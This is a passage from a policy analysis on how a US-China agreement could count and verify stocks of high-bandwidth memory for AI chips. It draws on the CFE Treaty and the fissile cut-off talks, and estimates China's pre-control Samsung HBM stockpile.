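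The CFE precedent supports counting only mounted memory if an unmounted stack is more like an unfinished tank, which the treaty exempted, than a stored one, which it counted. The exemption applied only to manufacture consistent with a state's normal practices. By that standard, a few weeks' supply of memory at a packaging plant would be exempt. A stockpile that Huawei is still drawing on two years later is harder to describe as work in progress.

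The parties exchanged their figures in Vienna on the day before they signed. An official history of American inspections under the CFE Treaty, on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, compares the atmosphere to a bazaar, with delegates collecting one another's data books from long rows of tables. The Soviet books caused trouble within days, because the figures were far below those Moscow had given for 1988. A later table in the same chapter, also on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, shows the change in the three main categories of land weapon:

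| Soviet weapons west of the Urals | July 1988 | November 1990 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 41,580 | 20,694 | 20,886 |
| Artillery | 42,400 | 13,828 | 28,572 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 57,800 | 29,348 | 28,452 |
| Total | 141,780 | 63,870 | 77,910 |

American officials told President George H. W. Bush that the discrepancy in the Soviet data was between 20,000 and 40,000 items. Soviet diplomats replied that their army had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000 tanks since 1989 and sent another 8,000 beyond the Urals, along with thousands of other weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals* puts the total moved east in 1990 at more than 50,000. The transfers were legal because nobody had yet signed the treaty.

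They greatly reduced what the Soviet Union had to destroy. Its eventual limit for tanks west of the Urals was 13,150. It would have had to get rid of more than 28,000 tanks to reach that limit from its 1988 holding, but only about 7,500 to reach it from the figure it declared. The number of Soviet units open to routine inspection also fell, from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000.

Western governments took several months to work out what had happened. In December 1990, the British minister Douglas Hogg told Parliament that Moscow had supplied only "partial information" about the weapons it had withdrawn (Hansard, 1990). The following month, American intelligence reduced its estimate of the discrepancy to between 2,000 and 3,000 items. The Soviet foreign minister had already sent Washington detailed figures in October, before the treaty was signed. The first American estimate was at least six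 times too high, even though satellites can photograph objects as large as tanks.

A second dispute concerned weapons that had stayed west of the Urals. The Soviet Union had transferred three motor rifle divisions to its naval infantry and put other equipment into new coastal defence units. It argued that these weapons, and armoured vehicles assigned to its nuclear rocket forces, did not count. The American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, available online from the Federation of American Scientists, puts the omissions at over 6,000 items initially and almost 5,500 after Moscow corrected its data. The other 21 signatories rejected the Soviet argument. James Woolsey, the chief American negotiator, told the Soviet defence minister that the United States would accept it "over my dead body", and Bush delayed sending the treaty to the Senate.

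The two sides settled both disputes in Vienna on 14 June 1991. The legally binding *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) capped the weapons in the disputed units and committed Moscow to remove 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 pieces of artillery to compensate for those in the naval and coastal units. The rocket forces could keep up to 1,701 armoured personnel carriers outside the treaty's limits. Neither side had to give up its reading of the treaty, but from then on weapons of the limited types would count "irrespective of assignment" unless the documents specifically exempted them.

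The United States and its allies got much less for the weapons beyond the Urals. In its *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), the Soviet government promised to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured combat vehicles and 7,000 pieces of artillery by the end of 1995. These 14,500 items were less than a third of what had moved. Other states could not inspect the work and had to rely on their satellites. Russia, which inherited the promise, missed the deadline because of the expense, and in 1996 the parties gave it until 2000.

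Under a mounted count, a party could do the same with memory. It could stop packaging chips a few months before the baseline date and store the stacks meant for them, without breaking any rule. It could also dispute what its chips were for, since the draft by Scher and colleagues defines an AI chip partly by its intended use. Counting mounted memory regardless of who owns the chip or what they say it is for would prevent some of these disputes. It would still leave out loose stacks, which would be much harder to see than a field of tanks.

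### Counting stacks at the packaging plant

Supporters of a mounted count could answer much of this objection by counting each stack when it enters a packaging plant, before anyone builds it into a chip. The CFE's *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information* similarly required parties to report each year how many weapons had entered or left the area west of the Urals.

Inspectors at a packaging plant would record the number and capacity of the stacks in each delivery and immediately add them to the party's total. Like failed packages under a full declaration, a stack would stay in the total until inspectors saw it destroyed, even if the plant sent it back to a warehouse. Old stock would therefore be counted as the party used it, and the party would not have to declare the whole stockpile on the first day.

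Suppose a plant starts with no memory and receives 40,000 stacks. Three months later it has shipped 4,000 Ascend 910Cs, which contain 32,000 stacks. It has 600 failed packages, containing another 4,800, and 3,200 stacks still in their trays:

32,000 + 4,800 + 3,200 = 40,000

The account balances. If the plant had shipped 4,500 chips instead, with the same failures and the same stock in trays, it would have used 4,000 stacks that nobody recorded on arrival. These figures would reveal the plant's packaging yield, as would the updates to a full declaration.

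This method depends on a complete list of the plants that can join HBM to a logic die, including foreign plants that do the work for either party. The draft by Scher and colleagues contains much of what is needed. It would put packaging under monitoring and stop AI chip production at any plant where monitoring was not feasible. Transfers of packaging equipment would require the consent of both the United States and China. But a party that had bought bonding machines before the agreement could set up a plant in secret, and the stacks sent there would not be counted.

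Inspectors would also need to work inside the plants, watching the receiving area or the bonding machines. Monitoring the gates, as the Americans did at Votkinsk, would not be enough, because a worker could carry a tray of dozens of HBM stacks in a bag. Companies guard their packaging methods closely and would probably resist such monitoring more than a count of finished chips in a data centre. It would also remove some of the saving for private firms.

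The monitoring should start on the baseline date. If it began only after the draft's 120 days, a party that could package 5,000 chips a week could make about 85,000 before then, using 680,000 HBM stacks. The owners would still have to declare the chips, but inspectors would have no plant records to check the declarations against.

Plant records also would not show how much memory remained in storage. The CFE parties partly solved this problem for weapons exempt from their treaty's limits. They had to report many of these, including weapons awaiting disposal and those used only for research, but not those still in manufacture. Parties to a memory cap could similarly report a national total for unmounted stacks without counting them toward the cap. They would give up some of the secrecy that makes counting only mounted memory attractive, but no company would have to publish its own stock.

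If the parties refused to report even a total, they could slow the use of any reserve by limiting packaging. A party with enough equipment for only 1,000 packages a week would need 50 weeks, instead of ten, to use up the 400,000 loose stacks in the earlier example. The draft would allow limits on each year's production of AI chips, but the parties would also have to limit the number of bonding machines, because a plant can run below its capacity for years and then speed up.

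## The case for leaving existing stocks out and limiting new supply

A supply cap limits only what each party makes or imports after an agreed date, so negotiators would not have to settle how much old HBM2E China has. This is attractive because nobody has published a full record of who bought the roughly 13 million stacks that Epoch AI estimates reached China before the controls, how many went into working chips, and how many ended up in failed packages.

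The old memory is also becoming less useful. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei uses up its stockpile in 2026, and anything left over will be far slower than the memory in newer chips. The smaller version of the Ascend 950DT uses four 24 GB stacks to deliver 4 terabytes per second, so each stack must supply about 1,000 GB/s, two and a half times as much as an HBM2E stack in the 910C.

Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, control 97 percent of HBM wafer production, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). (A wafer is the silicon disc that a manufacturer cuts into dies.) Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments could begin tracking AI chips either through declarations and inspections of existing chips or by monitoring the plants that make new ones. For HBM, the second approach would put inspectors in the memory factories from the first day.

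### How a supply cap would work

Each year, a party's production (P) plus its imports (I) minus its exports (X) would have to stay within a ceiling (L):

P + I − X ≤ L

Any count of imports would have to include the memory inside finished chips. The Trump administration has decided to let China buy Nvidia's H200, and 100,000 of those chips would bring in 14.1 million GB of memory, about as much as 880,000 of the old 16 GB stacks.

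The American account would also have to include memory that American companies buy but keep in South Korea or Taiwan, as a full declaration would. The amounts are large. Epoch AI assumes Nvidia alone takes 52 percent of the world's HBM output in 2026.

An exempt reserve matters most in the first years. Suppose the ceiling is 20 million GB a year and a party starts with 400,000 loose stacks, or 6.4 million GB. In the first year it can build chips with 26.4 million GB of memory, 32 percent more than the ceiling. Over five years it can use 106.4 million GB instead of 100 million, only 6.4 percent more.

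The choice of starting date could do more damage than the reserve. AI Frontiers reports that Huawei and other Chinese companies bought 7 million Samsung stacks, probably worth over $1 billion, in the month between the announcement of the US controls and their enforcement. A supply cap would tempt both sides to do the same, because anything delivered before the starting date would be exempt. The parties could avoid a rush by setting a starting date before the agreement is announced.

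The agreement would also need a rule for unfinished memory. Epoch AI assumes a five-month lag between the start of work on a wafer and the finished AI chip, so factories would have a lot of HBM in progress on any date. The simplest rule would count a stack when it passes its final test, regardless of when the factory began making it.

### The dispute over fissile material

Governments have argued for more than thirty years about a similar agreement on fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in nuclear weapons. In December 1993, the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to recommend a treaty banning the production of fissile material for weapons. The Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body in which any member can block a decision, asked the Canadian ambassador Gerald Shannon to find a basis for negotiations.

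Shannon (1995), in *Report of Ambassador Gerald E. Shannon of Canada on Consultations*, set out a mandate to negotiate a ban on the "production" of fissile material. Some delegations thought this covered only future production. Others thought it covered past production too, and still others also wanted to discuss how states manage the material. Shannon recorded their agreement that the mandate "does not preclude any delegation from raising" any of these issues, which allowed states with opposite views to accept the same text.

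NTI's *Proposed Fissile Material (Cut-off) Treaty (FMCT)*, a history of the proposal, reports that the committee Shannon had arranged never started work. The Conference appointed another in 1998 but did not revive it the following year. In 2000, the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) set a goal of finishing the cut-off treaty within five years, but negotiations have still not begun.

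The United States has repeatedly argued that the treaty should cover only new production. A French representative called it "the first logical step towards multilateral disarmament" in 2014 and said it would put a quantitative limit on the growth of arsenals. Such a limit would require little change from most of the established nuclear powers. The United States told the 2026 NPT review conference that it had kept a moratorium on production for weapons since the 1990s. *Strat View 2026* (2026), from the Pakistani research centre CISS, reports an American statement that China was the only one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states without a moratorium.

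Pakistan objects to a ban on new production alone because its rival India has large stocks of weapons-usable material. In 2013, it said such a ban would "lock in the advantage of those with the larger stockpiles". Iran, South Africa, Switzerland and Ireland also wanted the treaty to address existing stocks. That year, Pakistan and Egypt blocked a plan of work that gave the ban priority, and in 2015 Pakistan submitted its own outline of a treaty that included stocks.

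Pakistan's position has since hardened. In 2025, it told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that a treaty limited to future production was a "non-starter" and that its main supporters were states for which it would be "cost-free". It also said the Shannon mandate had "outlived its utility". The treaty's supporters held a ministerial meeting in New York that autumn. A working paper for the 2026 NPT review, available from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, still describes Shannon's report as one of the most significant results of three decades of work.

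The review conference ended in May 2026 without an agreement, as the previous two had, according to Dawn's *Nuclear non-proliferation, disarmament talks fail* (2026). Pakistan then held the last presidency of the Conference on Disarmament's 2026 session, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Pakistan assumes presidency of the United Nations Conference on Disarmament* (2026).

The pattern of support suggests that leaving stocks out mainly benefits states that already have enough. Shannon's wording got every delegation to accept a mandate by postponing the question of stocks, but a state that expected to lose on that question could still prevent the talks from starting. An agreement between the United States and China would need the consent of only two states, rather than the Conference's 65, but either could refuse for the same reason as Pakistan.

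### Who would gain from an exemption for HBM

The comparison with fissile material is imperfect in two ways. First, plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, while newer HBM can make an old stack unattractive within a few years. Second, the United States, which has the larger stock of AI chips, is still adding to it quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips in 2025, against 800,000 made by Huawei, and expects 5.9 million and 1.5 million respectively in 2026. A supply cap would burden American companies far more than a fissile cut-off would burden the American nuclear programme.

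Exempting finished chips would favour the American side, while exempting loose stacks might favour China if much of its old stockpile remains. The table compares two invented parties, each with a ceiling of 20 million GB a year.

| Memory (million GB) | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Mounted at the start | 300 | 60 |
| Loose at the start | 0 | 6.4 |
| New supply over five years | 100 | 100 |
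| Total after five years | 400 | 166.4 |

If neither side retires any chips, A's lead remains 233.6 million GB throughout, so B could fairly repeat Pakistan's complaint. But A's holding falls from 4.5 times B's to 2.4 times, so A could complain that the agreement was helping B catch up. B's loose stacks make only a small difference to either argument.

Unequal ceilings based on current supply would be much worse for China. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Freezing supply at 2026 levels would preserve roughly the current ratio, so China would do better to wait until 2028 to negotiate. China may have the same incentive to delay limits on its nuclear forces, since the United States alleged, in the statement that CISS reports, that China could reach nuclear parity within four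 or five years.

### How much of the new supply anyone controls

The American government has considerable influence over where most HBM goes. ServerNews' *Китайская CXMT начнёт производство передовой памяти HBM3E* (2026) quotes rounded estimates by Counterpoint Research that SK Hynix took 50 percent of world HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent. US export controls restrict all three companies' sales to China. The controls do not limit how much HBM the companies make or sell to American buyers, so a supply cap would need new rules.

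Washington has less control over Chinese production. It restricts sales of chip-making equipment, but AI Frontiers describes exemptions for Japanese and Dutch suppliers. One analysis it cites finds that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, probably has enough equipment to produce HBM through 2026 or 2027.

CXMT is still having trouble making advanced HBM. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that it planned to start producing HBM3E, a recent generation, even though as little as 20 percent of its chips were usable (*China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, 2026). Popa (*CXMT to start AI memory production*, 2026) puts the usable share at 20 to 30 percent, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix, and says CXMT intended to begin production within two months of late October. ServerNews reports that CXMT's HBM3E performed about as well in tests as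 SK Hynix's HBM3, the generation before.

China's total HBM output is uncertain. In February, AI Frontiers guessed that Chinese companies could make 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026, enough for 600,000 AI chips with eight stacks each. That calculation works only if each "die" is a whole stack. Epoch AI's much lower estimate is that CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, will supply Huawei with enough HBM for about 240,000 of the smaller 950DTs, or 960,000 stacks. Even this may be too high, since *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese maker was yet making HBM in volume. Negotiators who based China's ceiling on its current output would therefore still need a starting figure, and would have trouble agreeing on one.

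A more basic problem is that nobody has identified who makes Huawei's own HBM. The company announced "proprietary" HBM in September 2025, and AI Frontiers said that CXMT might make most of it, or Huawei might do so with partners. Downing writes that Huawei is now shipping its own HBM without naming the source. Huawei would have to disclose its suppliers before a supply cap could work, because inspectors cannot monitor an unidentified factory.

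Poor yields would make the monitoring harder because a factory could hide more working stacks among its rejects. If a factory makes a million stacks and reports that 25 percent work, it has 750,000 rejects. If 5 percent of those rejects are good, the factory has 37,500 unrecorded stacks, equal to 15 percent of its declared output. At a yield of 70 percent, the same rate of false labelling would hide only 15,000 stacks, about 2 percent of declared output. Inspectors would need to test samples of the rejects and watch the factory destroy them.

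A limit on wafers would be easier to check than a count of stacks, but it would not hold output steady. A factory that raised its yield from 20 to 70 percent would get three and a half times as much HBM from the same number of wafers.

The number of sites to monitor will probably also grow. Epoch AI names two more Chinese companies, JHICC and Swaysure, that are likely to have meaningful HBM capacity by 2030. It also reports that analysts expect CXMT to triple its total memory capacity by then, while the share devoted to HBM could rise from 9 percent to more than 30 percent. Inspectors might also have to monitor CXMT's ordinary memory lines, in case it moved wafers from them into undeclared HBM. Starting before this expansion would be better for inspectors, but China has reason to prefer starting after it.

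### A closed list of exempt stacks

The main objection to exempting old stock is that new or smuggled memory could pass as old. If inspectors found 20,000 recently built Ascend 910Cs in 2028, the owner could claim that their memory dated from 2024, and make the same claim about another 20,000 the following year.

Stacks falsely declared as old could also be made domestically. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported in January that JHICC was making HBM2E, the same generation as most of the stockpile, though only on a limited scale for verification and niche uses.

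Supporters of a supply cap could reply by proposing a one-time list. Each party would have perhaps 60 days to list every old stack it wanted to exempt, and could add nothing afterwards. A packaging plant that used a listed stack would remove it from the list. Any stack that appeared neither on the list nor in the records of new supply would breach the agreement. A list of 400,000 loose stacks could then account for at most 50,000 new 910Cs, however many the owner claimed to have built from old memory.

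The list would also change the parties' incentives. Under a fixed cap on total holdings, a party gains by hiding memory. With the list, a party has reason to declare every existing stack, because listed stacks don't count toward the cap and unlisted ones are illegal to use. It would instead be tempted to invent entries, since listing 100,000 imaginary stacks would let it pass off 100,000 new ones as existing stock. Baseline inspections could catch this, as they could under a full declaration.

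The inspections would have to happen soon after the list closed, before the party could fill the gaps with new stacks. A party might also secretly use its listed stacks and replace them with new HBM2E from JHICC. Seals on the storage containers and a reliable way of identifying individual stacks would help to prevent that.

A closed list brings back much of the work a supply cap was supposed to avoid. It would have to include finished chips as well as loose stacks, or a party could present a 910C built in 2028 as one it already had in 2026. The result would resemble a full declaration, except that the listed memory would not count toward the ceiling. The parties would still avoid arguing over past purchases, because the list would record what they had on the closing date and not how they got it.

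The parties could also apply stricter rules to some of the old stock. NTI describes a 2009 draft of the fissile material treaty by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts. The draft would have let states keep material for weapons but required them to declare whatever exceeded their military needs and place it under international monitoring. In an HBM agreement, each party could likewise exempt the stacks it still planned to use and put the rest in sealed storage. Huawei, for example, would give up little by sealing HBM2E it no longer wanted for the 910C.

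The exemption could also expire after a year or two, and any unused stacks would then count toward the ceiling. A party like the one in the earlier example could use up its reserve in ten weeks, so it would have plenty of time.

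## How many pre-control stacks were bought and how many are left

Several publications give an estimate of 13 million pre-control stacks, but they all seem to have taken it from one research firm, SemiAnalysis, and neither Samsung nor any Chinese buyer has confirmed it. The number still in storage is even less certain, because it depends on how many chips Huawei has made since, how many failed in packaging, and how much of the memory went to other companies.

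### The purchases

The stockpiling became public in August 2024, four months before the controls. Reuters' *Chinese firms stock high-end Samsung chips amid pending US curbs* (2024) cites three people familiar with the matter, who said Huawei, Baidu and some start-ups had been buying more HBM from Samsung since early that year. One said China accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024. Buyers mainly wanted HBM2E, which was then two generations old. They had few other suppliers because American AI companies had booked the other manufacturers' output and Micron had stopped selling HBM to China the year before.

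Reuters gave no count of stacks and called the volume hard to estimate. Its sources named buyers ranging from Tencent to satellite manufacturers, so Huawei was not the only company with a stockpile.

A second account came in March 2025 from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. Unnamed industry sources told CSIS that Huawei had, by its own expectations, enough HBM for at least a full year of production. Most of that HBM came from Samsung, possibly through shell companies, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

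Figures in the same report allow a rough conversion of a year's supply into stacks. Government officials told CSIS that Huawei had more than 2 million logic dies from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, enough for 1 million Ascend 910Cs, and CSIS thought Huawei probably had enough memory for them. One million 910Cs need 8 million stacks.

The following month, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), a SemiAnalysis article, said that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks before any ban. In September, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) gave the same total for China as a whole, with a partial breakdown. The first and third rows below were calculated by subtraction.

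| Source of the stacks | Millions |
|---|---|
| Samsung, outside the last month | 4.4 |
| Samsung, between the announcement of the controls and the compliance date | 7.0 |
| Other suppliers and routes | 1.6 |
| Total | 13.0 |

At 16 GB per stack, the total is 208 million GB. The figures are SemiAnalysis's own, and the chart beside them lists no other source. Patel and colleagues explain that Samsung had so much to sell because it had failed to win a place in the supply chain for Western AI chips.

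Later publications add little independent support. AI Frontiers also gives a total of 13 million but says all of them came from Samsung, 6 million before the announcement and 7 million after it. Anyone checking Samsung's sales records should therefore find 13 million stacks if AI Frontiers is right, and 11.4 million if the earlier account is. Epoch AI starts its model from 13 million but elsewhere says "more than 10 million".

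Some of the 1.6 million stacks in the third row may not be pre-control stock. Patel and colleagues say these stacks came through other providers "and methods of shipment", and the same article describes traders who sent Samsung memory into China after the ban, packaged with non-functional chips. If the 13 million includes any of those later shipments, the pre-control total is less than 13 million.

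The 7 million stacks that reached China in the last month, between 2 and 31 December 2024, also make the cut-off date far more important. If the parties chose 2 December, when the rule formally took effect, more than half of the stockpile would count as post-control and only about 6 million stacks would remain pre-control.

Seven million stacks would contain 56 million memory dies, which is a lot to deliver in a month. Given the five-month lag in Epoch AI's model, Samsung must already have had most of the stacks in stock or well advanced in production when it read the new rule. That is plausible for a company short of Western customers. The deliveries may also have taken longer than a month, since Patel and colleagues later say that Samsung exported as much as it could "in that one quarter".

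### What Samsung has said

Samsung declined to comment to Reuters in 2024. In April 2025, after SemiAnalysis published its first estimate, a spokesperson replied to Wccftech's *Huawei’s Ascend 910C AI Chip Cluster “CloudMatrix” To Outperform NVIDIA’s “Blackwell” GB200* (2025) with one line, saying the company "strictly complies with the export regulations set forth by the US government". Samsung also refused to confirm anything about its clients, according to The Korea Times' *US regulations on China-bound chips to weigh on Samsung Electronics* (2025).

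Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* reported the 910C teardown in October 2025. Samsung and SK Hynix said at the time that they had not dealt with Huawei since the United States restricted it in 2020, according to GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips’*.

None of these statements contradicts the estimate, because Samsung could have supplied 11.4 million stacks without ever having Huawei as a client. Samsung could legally sell HBM2E to many Chinese companies until the end of December 2024, and Patel and colleagues say that its Chinese customers passed the memory on to Huawei.

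Samsung's published accounts are not much more helpful. Its sales in China rose by 53.8 percent in 2024, to 64.93 trillion won, or about $46 billion. Samsung did not break the figure down, but The Korea Times reports that analysts widely attributed the growth to HBM stockpiling. The estimated purchases would explain only a small part of it. Epoch AI values smuggled HBM at $15 per gigabyte, and at that price Samsung's stacks would have cost about $2.7 billion:

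11.4 million × 16 GB × $15 = $2.74 billion

Samsung's sales in China rose by about $16 billion, almost six times as much. Its average memory price also rose by about 63 percent that year, which would have increased its revenue in China even if it had shipped no more HBM. Its accounts are therefore compatible with 11.4 million stacks, but also with half or twice that number.

황 reports in *삼성전자 4분기 반도체 영업익 2.9조…1분기 실적 개선 제한적* that Samsung's HBM revenue in the last quarter of 2024 was 1.9 times that of the previous quarter. The increase would fit a rush of Chinese orders in December, but Kim Jae-june, a vice-president in Samsung's memory business, attributed it to expanded supplies of the newer HBM3E to makers of graphics processors and to data centre customers. He added that HBM revenue was slightly below Samsung's forecast.

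Samsung's sales forecast is better evidence. Samsung warned of slow AI chip sales in the first quarter of 2025 because of the US restrictions on China, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Samsung warns of slow AI chip sales in 1Q* (2025). It would have had no need to say so if it sold little HBM to China. TrendForce's *Samsung to Supply Enhanced HBM3E by Q1 End* (2025) gives a second reason for the expected dip, which was that large customers were waiting for an improved version of HBM3E. Samsung did not say how much of the dip came from each.

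### A material balance

A material balance compares what a party acquired with what it used, lost and still has. Here nobody outside China knows the last of these, so the calculation has to run the other way:

loose stacks left = stacks bought − (stacks in working chips ÷ packaging yield) − stacks used by other firms

The first term is 13 million, enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs if nothing went wrong in packaging.

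For the second term, Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. The other 152,000 were presumably 910Bs. The 2025 figure is partly a forecast, because the article came out in September of that year.

The 910B, the 910C's predecessor, uses four stacks instead of eight. Epoch AI lists its memory as 64 GB, which is four stacks of 16 GB. That fits the design of the 910C, which joins two of the 910B's logic dies.

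| Chips shipped | Number | Stacks per chip | Stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, all treated as 910Bs | 507,000 | 4 | 2,028,000 |
| 2025, 910Bs | 152,000 | 4 | 608,000 |
| 2025, 910Cs | 653,000 | 8 | 5,224,000 |
| Total | 1,312,000 | | 7,860,000 |

With no losses, 5.14 million stacks would be left. Any 910Cs among the 2024 shipments would lower this a little. If there were 100,000 of them, Huawei would have used another 400,000 stacks.

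But there were certainly losses. AI Frontiers assumes that 70 percent of packaged AI chips work, industry sources told CSIS that about 75 percent of 910Cs survived packaging in early 2025, and Epoch AI uses 80 percent. At 70 percent, Huawei would have needed 11.23 million stacks to ship the chips in the table:

7.86 million ÷ 0.70 = 11.23 million

This leaves 1.77 million stacks, about a third of the figure without losses.

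The third term, use by other firms, has the weakest evidence. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of the stockpile went to Huawei, which leaves 2.6 million stacks for other firms. Each percentage point of that split equals 130,000 stacks. Nobody has published a count of the pre-control stacks inside chips from Cambricon, Baidu or the smaller designers. The last row of the next table assumes that these firms received 20 percent of the stockpile and had used all of it by the end of 2025.

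| Millions of stacks | No losses | 80% yield | 75% yield | 70% yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought before the controls | 13.00 | 13.00 | 13.00 | 13.00 |
| Used for Huawei's shipments, including failures | 7.86 | 9.83 | 10.48 | 11.23 |
| Left before other firms' use | 5.14 | 3.18 | 2.52 | 1.77 |
| Left if other firms used 20 percent | 2.54 | 0.58 | −0.08 | −0.83 |

A negative stock is impossible, so at least one input behind the last two figures must be wrong, or smuggled memory made up the difference. The estimate's sensitivity to its inputs is more important. Lowering the yield from 80 to 70 percent removes 1.4 million stacks, and the choice of whether to count other firms removes 2.6 million. Both changes are large compared with the remaining stock being estimated.

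### A check from logic dies

Another way to estimate how much memory Huawei used is to count the logic dies it packaged and multiply by four, since both the 910B and the 910C use four stacks per die. The estimate doesn't depend on how many of the chips were 910Cs or how many packages failed, because a failed package uses up dies and memory in the same proportion.

Patel and colleagues report that Huawei received more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC. To package all of them, it would have needed about 11.6 million stacks:

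2.9 million × 4 = 11.6 million

In September 2025 they expected these dies to run out within nine months. If they were right, Huawei had used about 11.6 million stacks by mid-2026, leaving only 1.4 million of the original 13 million for other firms, for storage and for the additional dies Huawei was getting from the Chinese foundry SMIC.

This method has its own weaknesses. Some dies fail their tests before packaging and never use any memory, and some of the memory in the chips may have been smuggled. The number of dies is also uncertain, and the same calculation with the 2 million dies that officials described to CSIS gives 8 million stacks. Still, an inspector with access to TSMC's delivery records could estimate memory use without relying on Huawei's account of its own failures.

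### Why the published estimates disagree

Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025. The chips in their shipment figures contain only 7.86 million of the 13 million stacks, but ordinary assumptions can account for the rest. If the yield was 75 percent and a fifth of the stockpile went to other firms, almost none would be left.

Epoch AI concluded in 2026 that Huawei still had a substantial stock at the start of the year. The footnotes to its report give enough detail to repeat the calculation:

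1. Huawei received 80 percent of 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.
2. In late 2024 and 2025 it made about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, which contain 6.08 million stacks.
3. At an 80 percent yield, making them took 7.6 million stacks.
4. That left 2.8 million stacks, enough to assemble 350,000 910Cs, of which 280,000 would work.

The report's main text gives a higher figure of 430,000 910Cs, based on the remaining stockpile "plus smuggled HBM in 2025". A reader could easily take this to mean that 150,000 of the chips made in 2026 would contain smuggled memory. The footnotes describe something different. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei put the smuggled memory into 910Cs in 2025 and so saved an equal amount of old stock for the following year. On that assumption, all 430,000 chips in 2026 would use pre-control stacks, and Huawei would have started the year with 4.3 million of them:

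430,000 × 8 ÷ 0.80 = 4.3 million

The additional 1.5 million stacks depend on a very rough estimate of smuggling. Epoch AI treated two Samsung distributors' revenue above its normal level as sales of smuggled HBM, then divided that excess by $15 per gigabyte. If the true price was $10, the same revenue would represent 50% more memory. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative and says readers should treat it as a scenario.

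The two accounts differ most on 2024. Epoch AI deducts only the chips Huawei made late that year, while the balance above deducts the whole year's shipments. If Epoch AI used SemiAnalysis's shipments for both years and kept its other assumptions, its estimate of Huawei's remaining stacks, before counting smuggling, would fall from 2.8 million to about 575,000, enough for fewer than 60,000 working 910Cs.

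The right treatment depends on what the 13 million figure measures. If it counts every stack China had ever bought, the stacks used in all chips made from those purchases have to be subtracted, perhaps including some from 2023. If it counts the stacks on hand when the controls began, only those used in later production should be subtracted. SemiAnalysis writes that Samsung "provided" 11.4 million stacks, which sounds like a running total of deliveries, but it does not give a starting date. A declaration would need to state the date and whether the number counted stacks on hand or stacks delivered over a period.

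Huawei may also have made far fewer chips than either firm believes. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, less than half of SemiAnalysis's 653,000. With the other shipments unchanged, 5.8 million stacks would be left at a 70 percent yield and 6.7 million at 80 percent, before subtracting other firms' use.

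The Bloomberg figures are at least consistent with each other. At an 80 percent yield, 600,000 working 910Cs would take 6 million stacks, slightly less than the 6.7 million Huawei would have had. Patel and colleagues reject an even lower reported figure of 200,000 Ascend chips as "significantly off the mark". They argue that SMIC needed only a small part of its capacity to make more than a million dies. That shows Huawei could have obtained enough logic dies for higher output, but not that it packaged them.

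| Source of the assumptions | Stacks left at the end of 2025 (millions) | Whose stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | About 0 | All of China |
| Epoch AI, ignoring smuggled memory | 2.8 | Huawei |
| Epoch AI, with smuggled memory used first | 4.3 | Huawei |
| IEEE ComSoc for 910C output, 70% yield | 5.8 | All of China, before other firms' use |

Epoch AI's two estimates are the easiest of these to defend, mainly because Epoch AI shows its steps. But assuming a packaging yield of 70 percent instead of its 80 would reduce its estimate of 2.8 million stacks to 1.7 million, enough for 150,000 working 910Cs instead of 280,000.

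### Signs of shortage in 2026

Epoch AI assumes in its model that the stockpile ran out in 2026. No one has reported direct evidence of this, but news from the second half of the year is broadly consistent with it.

*Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reports that the chip had sold out there by late August. In September, China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) cited a Reuters report that Huawei had raised the price of its Ascend 950DT card to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), 20 to 50 percent above its quote two months before. Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX also raised their prices as HBM became more expensive. By November, Huawei was telling some clients to find their own HBM, according to *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026).

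The price of the 950DT is weak evidence of how much old stock is left, because that chip cannot use HBM2E. A company could badly need new memory and still have plenty of old stacks. The sold-out 910C is better evidence, since it can use the old stacks, but Huawei could also have sold out because demand was high or because it was short of something other than HBM.

The shortage makes it less likely that a large stock remains for commercial reasons, because a company that could sell every 910C it made would have had little commercial reason to leave usable HBM2E in storage. It might have kept some as a strategic reserve or to repair existing systems. A small designer whose chip never reached production might also have stacks it could not use, although it could now sell them at a good price.

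### What would be on the list

If Epoch AI is right and Huawei has used up its share, the 13 million stacks would now be in roughly the following places. The figures extend Epoch AI's model to the end of 2026.

| Where the stacks are | Millions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In Huawei's working chips | 8.32 | 64% |
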